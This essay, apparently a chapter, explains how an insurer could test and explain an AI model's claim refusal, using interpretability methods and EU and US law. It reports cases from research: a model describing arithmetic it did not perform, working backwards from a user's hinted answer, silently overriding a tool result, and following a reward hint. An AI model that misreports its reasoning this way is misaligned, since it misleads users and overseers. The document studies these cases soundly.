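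People may gain even less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which may well be due to chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the next answer. This is a small study of an older model, but an insurer that sends a model's explanation to a claimant should worry about raising the claimant's confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

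### Using an explanation as a hypothesis

A model's explanation of its own decision is most useful when someone can test it. Getting the explanation takes only one extra request, and each factor in it can be tested by editing the input. If the model writes that the apology in the letter counted against the claimant, the insurer can delete the apology and run the file again. In the invented results, refusals fell only from 24 to 23 out of 30, so the insurer would reject that explanation.

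Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against relying on a single run, since a model may explain the same decision differently each time. The insurer could collect 20 explanations and list every factor mentioned in any of them, including those found only in the reasoning. If only one of the 20 mentions the earlier claim, the insurer can still test that factor, which it might otherwise have missed. When there are too many factors to test, the model's stated confidence may help the insurer decide which to test first. In the NSG study, explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 raised prediction accuracy by 17 points when the model reported high confidence and by 3 points when it reported low confidence.

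The list will still have gaps. Gender never appeared in GPT-3.5's explanations in the nursing example, so the insurer should add its own factors to test, even if they are missing from all 20 explanations. These should especially include personal characteristics, opinions expressed by staff, and the order of the documents.

All this requires the model that made the decision. If the provider has withdrawn that model, the insurer can't check an explanation from the replacement model and shouldn't give it to the claimant as the reason for the refusal.

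## Reading the model's internal activations

Edits to the claims file show how the refusal depends on the input, but not what happens between the input and the answer. An important step in between sometimes does not appear in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache, nausea, abdominal pain and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, and the model's answer was "visual disturbances". The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but the model's activations represented it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. Deleting symptoms from the prompt could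 have shown which ones mattered, but not that the answer depended on an internal representation of a diagnosis.

A hidden step could also matter to the claimant. The note N might raise the probability of refusal because the model treats an earlier claim as a sign of dishonesty, or because it mixes up the dates of the two claims. Editing the date in the note would help distinguish these explanations, but only someone who had thought of the mix-up would try it. Activations might also show whether the model took the 30-day rule from the policy or from the FAQ text, which deleting text from the input cannot show.

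### Tracing a circuit

The numbers inside a feed-forward step, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the model's activity in terms of features. A feature is a learned pattern that is active on few tokens and often matches something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses features to trace a single output back to the prompt.

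The method starts by replacing the model's feed-forward steps with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate them. The training penalises imitation errors and the use of many features at once. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

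For a smaller 18-layer model, the imitation predicted the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back the exact difference between the imitation and the original, and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. This makes the output match exactly, but nobody can interpret the added differences, which are called error nodes.

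Next comes the tracing. With attention fixed, the direct influence of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A source with an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6. Software calculates these contributions from the chosen output token back to the words of the prompt, which gives an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the software keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

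The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers must test it on the original model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The graph for this prompt contains a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step.

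### How the model added 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59, the graph showed two paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other determined from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

Interventions supported the two-path account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the rough size of the sum. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

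Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learning to add through a separate process that may produce a different method. The insurer's model could likewise describe a subtraction of 30 from 35 that it never performed. This would do the claimant little harm because the notice was late either way.

In another of their examples, a more worrying one, a user asked for five times the cosine of 23,423 and said that he had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Changing the user's figure changed the model's answer to match, so editing the prompt alone would have revealed the dependence. The trace also showed that the model had worked backwards from the figure instead of calculating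 the cosine.

### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in those, the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model did.

The most serious gap for the insurer is that the graph can show that attention moved information from one position to another, but not why, because the method takes the attention weights as given. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active just after option B, but omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph of a one-word choice between "refuse" and "approve" could easily omit the reason for the decision in the same way.

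Error nodes can hide part of the model's computation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default. If something in the file had suppressed a feature that normally leads the model to excuse late notice, the graph would not include that feature unless someone thought to add it.

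The number of features is another obstacle. At 235 active features per token, the insurer's 1,184-token input would have about 278,000, not counting the connections between them. The labels are also uncertain. The researchers first labelled one feature "6 plus 9" when it was for "sum ends in 5", and corrected this only because they could check every two-digit addition. A feature for suspicion can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every case in which it should be active.

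In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons, and that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, investigators could study the original model directly, instead of using a second network and having to check whether it works the same way.

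### Tools that describe an activation

Circuit tracing follows a computation through many layers. Other tools are meant to describe the content of the activation at one layer and one token.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A short list of active features and their strengths | It learns to rebuild the activation from as few features as possible |
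| Activation oracle | An activation and a question about it | An answer in words | It learns from questions whose answers are known from the original text |
| Natural-language autoencoder | An activation | A description of a few paragraphs | One model writes the description, another rebuilds the activation from it, and both learn to reduce the error |

A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of unlabeled features, too many for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses language models to write and score the labels.

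Activation oracles avoid this step because their output is in ordinary language. *LatentQA*, a forerunner, trained a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. The training data is a weakness because trainers can only use questions they can answer themselves, such as what a system prompt contained, while investigators want to ask about things nobody knows.

Natural-language autoencoders need no such answers. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the company judges a description by how well a second copy of the model can rebuild the activation from it. If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat h$ the rebuilt one, training reduces the average of

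$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first trained both copies on summaries of text, which let the copies recover 30 to 40 percent of the variation in activations. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

One case closely resembles a disputed decision. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A log would show the discrepancy but not its cause. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this.

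The descriptions also include made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. The descriptions were more often right about general themes than about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. But the researchers could check only claims about the input text, and there is no comparable check on a statement such as "the model distrusts this customer".

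### From a description to a cause

Even an accurate description shows only that an activation contains some information. The model might represent the claimant's occupation at every layer without using it in the decision. This may partly explain why three such tools did not help Karvonen and colleagues predict the effects of edits.

An intervention can test whether the decision depended on what the activation represents. Suppose a natural-language autoencoder describes the activation at the last token as being about a customer with a suspicious history. The insurer could change the description to "an ordinary history", use the autoencoder's second model to turn both descriptions into activations, and add the difference to the original activation during a replay. Suppose the probability of "refuse" then fell from 0.80 to about 0.55, the same as without note N, while random changes of the same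 size had little effect. The note probably affected the decision through that impression of the customer.

In one such experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse theme when Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were strange. In another, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token increased the share of odd answers more than a random change did. This result is more convincing because the edit reversed the expected consequence without naming the intended answer.

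A failed intervention is harder to interpret. If "refuse" stayed at 0.80, the model might not have used the information, or it might have had a second copy elsewhere, as when the FAQ text makes up for the loss of the policy clause. Strong interventions can also push activations far outside their normal range. Ameisen and colleagues often reverse a feature's value instead of setting it to zero, and choose the range of layers where this has the largest effect on the output. An effect found this way shows that the feature can influence the answer, but it may be larger than the feature's influence in the original run.

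In activation patching, an investigator overwrites the output of one component, such as an attention head, and measures how the answer changes. Testing every attention head in Llama-3.1-8B takes 1,024 runs, and testing every neuron would take hundreds of thousands, so it helps to know beforehand which components to test.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) score all the components with less computation, using one forward and one backward pass. Their method starts from the vector that the final matrix uses to score a chosen word, such as "refuse". It carries this vector back through the layers, using the saved activations to make each step linear. A component scores highly if its output points in the same direction as the vector that reaches it. As with layer-wise relevance propagation, the scores depend on how the method divides credit between queries,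 keys and values.

The researchers also used the method to rank input tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each ranking by how much of the right answer's probability remained with only the top tokens, minus how much remained without them. The method scored 30.2 on film reviews, against 11.9 for the best of eight other methods, but its lead on reading comprehension was only 74.8 to 72.4. An insurer could use such scores to choose a few components to patch, which would give direct evidence with a small fraction of the computation needed to patch every component.

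### Where the work stands and who can do it

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely, and circuit tracing was part of that effort. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. There is also more need for such tools, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and because Anthropic has had to investigate several incidents in which its models misbehaved. Monitors built on these tools already run in production, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering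 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

The change mostly helps someone who wants one refusal explained, because incident investigation, which means finding out what drove a particular decision, is now a priority in its own right. It is not realistic to ask for a full account of every step from the claims file to the word "refuse".

All these methods require access to the model's weights or at least its activations. If the insurer uses a hosted model, only the provider, or an outside expert it gives access to, can use them. An insurer that runs an open-weight model can use public tools. The *circuit-tracer* software can build attribution graphs and alter features for any model that already has trained transcoders, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released natural-language autoencoders for several popular open models. But these tools may fit less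 well if the insurer has trained its copy further on old claims, and training a new cross-layer transcoder takes considerable computing and expertise. The claimant can't check any of this herself because she has neither the weights nor the recorded tokens.

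## Giving the explanation to the person affected

The claimant can't run any of these tests herself, so she depends on what the insurer writes to her. EU law gives her some right to a proper explanation. The leading judgment on what that explanation must contain is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began with a credit check for a mobile phone contract.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

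An Austrian phone company refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to say more than it already had.

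The agency had told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling nevertheless decided that the agency had complied. CK sued again in Vienna, and the court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

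The Vienna court had also noticed that the explanation seemed to be false. The information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but according to the profile behind the refusal, she couldn't afford even 10 euros a month. The agency had apparently explained a different calculation from the one the phone company acted on. CK could see that something was wrong only because the two results were opposites, and she would probably have believed a poor score from the wrong calculation.

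### What the Court requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15 lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them and get a copy. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for the person. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether those words created a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the EU held that they do.

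A person can require the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, at least in principle. She must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used, and it must explain this however complex the system is. In CK's case, the Court held that the agency must explain how it obtained the real profile, if the Vienna court confirmed that there were two.

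An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court reasoned instead that people need an explanation mainly so that they can contest a decision, which they can't do without understanding the reasons. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. An insurer that sent the claimant a table of attention weights would presumably fail for the same reason.

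The Court suggested a simpler explanation for profiling like CK's. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An insurer that can rerun its model is well placed to give this kind of counterfactual explanation. But the Court only offered it as a possibility, and a single counterfactual might not be enough. For example, a counterfactual about the reporting date would not tell the claimant about the note on her earlier claim, which is also her personal data.

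The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is accurate, since an organisation could otherwise give false information. The Court answered that she can check her personal data, but it did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores. Someone who suspects that an explanation is false will probably need a regulator or a court to find out.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

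The Court ruled that the agency could not refuse an answer on grounds of secrecy, but it did not order the agency to publish its method. An organisation that thinks the required information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion, because the authority or court must weigh each case.

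If the note N names a witness to the earlier claim, the insurer could black out the name and disclose the rest, since the Court prefers ways of sharing data that respect everyone's rights. But the insurer could not use the witness's privacy to justify concealing that the note existed.

Such disputes can take a long time. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the judgment in Luxembourg. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

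### Which decisions the GDPR covers

The right to an explanation mainly concerns decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

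A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved. According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which Rijo quotes, human involvement must be more than "a token review". In the insurance case, the log shows that a handler confirmed the refusal 40 seconds after the model produced it, without opening the letter. A court could well decide that the model alone made that decision. Refusing the claim also affects the claimant's contractual rights, so in the EU she would probably be entitled to an explanation.

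In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions about its drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. The case covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, adds that no human took part in these decisions and that drivers could not earn money on the platform while their accounts were blocked.

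The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, according to Sterling's Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026). Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions, but that finding concerned the duty to inform people when collecting their data. The case is therefore more relevant to the handler's 40 seconds than to how an explanation should be worded.

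The United Kingdom moved away from the EU rule in February 2026. Its law now generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people the right to ask a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III and has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the right can apply even if a handler reads the file carefully before following the model's recommendation.

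Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the logging duties, did not change this date. It delays only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter.

However, the right may have little practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. A claimant could argue that Article 86 already covers every system on the list, but a company could reply that none of them is legally high-risk until the classification rule applies. The amendment doesn't settle the question. Article 86 may not cover the fictional insurer anyway, because Annex III probably doesn't include systems used only to manage claims.

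### Reasons for refusing credit

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) therefore considers that it does not cover credit scoring, which falls under the Consumer Credit Directive. If a credit assessment involves any automated processing, the directive lets the consumer ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. These rules have applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

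The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but for decades it has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons. As of 2025, Regulation B, which implements the Act, required a lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either to state the reasons or to tell her that she could ask for them. Saying only that she had failed to reach a qualifying score was not enough.

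The official commentary on Regulation B required the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. It did not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender could give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough. The US rule therefore doesn't require the counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested. It also covers only credit, so it would not help someone whose insurance claim had failed.

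### Legal compliance without a useful explanation

Górski argues that rights like these can become a "regulatory fiction", in which organisations comply formally without helping anyone. Most explanation methods are designed for developers. In studies he cites, people shown a text with an AI system's highlights were unsure how to interpret them, and tax lawyers found the output of such methods completely unlike the material they normally worked with. A customer who is told how much weight a model gives to income across all applications may learn nothing about what determined the decision on her own.

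Górski's alternative is "justifiable AI". We expect a judge to explain a ruling with the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not with a description of which neurons fired. Górski thinks a bank should give its customers the same kind of explanation.

The judgment in CK's case, which predates Górski's paper, already answers part of this criticism. Under that judgment, an explanation doesn't comply with the GDPR if the customer can't understand it well enough to contest the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the law, also concludes that the EU right "now has content". Górski's practical worry remains, because few people will spend years in court to get a better explanation.

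Górski's remedy also has a problem, because a justification can be sound even when something else drove the decision. The insurer's first reply cited the date, the policy clause and the conclusion that follows from them, as Górski asks, but omitted the note. He acknowledges that a technical explanation can reveal that a model counts a person's age against her, which she could use in legal proceedings. A bank that wrote only a justification would have little reason to mention age.

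The claimant therefore needs to know which factors led to the model's decision and whether the policy supports it. A justification could be enough on its own if a handler decided the claim again and relied on the reasons in the letter, because the decision would then be the handler's and the letter would no longer have to explain the model.

### Why the insurer may lack the evidence

The organisation that owes an explanation often can't produce one. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describe an AI-assisted decision as the result of a chain of models, data sources, software and human interventions, often controlled by different companies. A company's logs often miss parts of what shaped a result, such as the retrieved documents or the thresholds. Górski adds that each company may know only its own part of the system, because of technical problems, poor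 communication or trade secrecy.

In CK's case, the phone company refused the contract, but the agency had made the assessment. The Court had already held, in the SCHUFA case of 2023, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, so the person can ask the agency for an explanation.

This helps less when no single company has all the information needed to explain the decision, as when the insurer uses a hosted language model whose provider hides the model's instructions and reasoning. The procedure for trade secrets doesn't solve this, because the insurer can't give a court material it never received. A data protection authority can demand information from the insurer and from companies that process personal data on the insurer's behalf, but it can't obtain records if nobody made them.

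### Two letters

With the record and the test results from the invented case, the insurer can write to the claimant. It might send this letter:

> We have refused your claim because you reported the loss late.

The insurer has good evidence for this sentence, since the claimant's own letter gives the delay and an earlier date prevented most refusals. It is still a poor explanation because it doesn't tell the claimant which rule she broke or how late is too late, and it gives her no reason to ask about the note. If the GDPR applies, the insurer's letter probably doesn't meet its requirements either, since she can't tell which of her personal data the insurer used.

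A better letter still fits on one page. The left column below contains its full text, and the right column gives the evidence for each sentence.

| The letter | The insurer's evidence |
|---|---|
| On 6 October 2026, an AI model assessed your claim and its answer was to refuse it. | Record 4172, which contains the exact input and output |
| An employee confirmed the refusal without opening your letter. | Record 4175 |
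| The rule that decided the result was that you must report a loss within 30 days, and your letter says that you took 35. | The model refused in all six runs that included the rule and approved in both runs without it; the claimant's letter gives the delay |
| If you had reported the loss after 30 days, the model would very probably have approved your claim. | 5 refusals in 30 runs at 30 days, against 23 at 31 days and 24 at 35; two control edits had little effect |
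| The model also used a note about an earlier claim, which raised its probability of refusal from 55 to 80 percent. | Probabilities of 0.55 without the note and 0.80 with it, with everything else unchanged |
| Without the note, the model would still have refused your claim, but only narrowly. | 0.55 is just above 0.50, where the decision changes |
| We found this out by running the same model again on copies of your file, with parts removed or changed. | Test log; hashes of the model file and the original input match record 4172 |
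| We have not tested whether a good reason for the delay would have changed the result, and we do not know how the model reached its answer internally. | The log contains no such tests and no study of activations |
| You can ask us for a copy of the note, tell us if it is wrong, and send us anything that explains the delay. | No test needed; the GDPR gives rights to access and correct personal data and to contest the decision |
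| An employee will then read your whole file and decide the claim again. | A promise by the insurer, which its log should later confirm |

The fourth sentence includes "very probably" because 30 runs can't give an exact rate. The 95 percent interval for the refusal rate at 30 days is about 7 to 34 percent. The whole interval is well below half, so the insurer can be fairly confident that the live system would have approved the claim.

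The letter gives the note's effect as a percentage because "the note played a part" could describe an effect of almost any size. It leaves out the Shapley values because their equal scores would probably mislead her. The sentence about the narrow margin may help her most, because she can learn from it that correcting the note and sending further evidence, such as the hospital letter in the invented case, could together change the result.

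The second sentence will embarrass the insurer, and a manager may want to remove it. But the claimant needs it to judge whether a person really considered her claim, and her right to contest an automated decision may depend on it. The letter doesn't need to name the employee.

The explanation ends with ways to contest the decision because people in the Dublin experiment were less inclined to appeal after reading one. A clear account of the refusal could discourage the claimant from sending the document that would win her case.

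The hashes, run counts and exact edits belong in a separate file that the insurer can give to the claimant's lawyer, a regulator or a court. If the insurer had lost the original input or access to the model, it would have no test results. It would then have to delete the sentences about what decided the result and what would have changed it, and tell the claimant that it doesn't know why the model refused.
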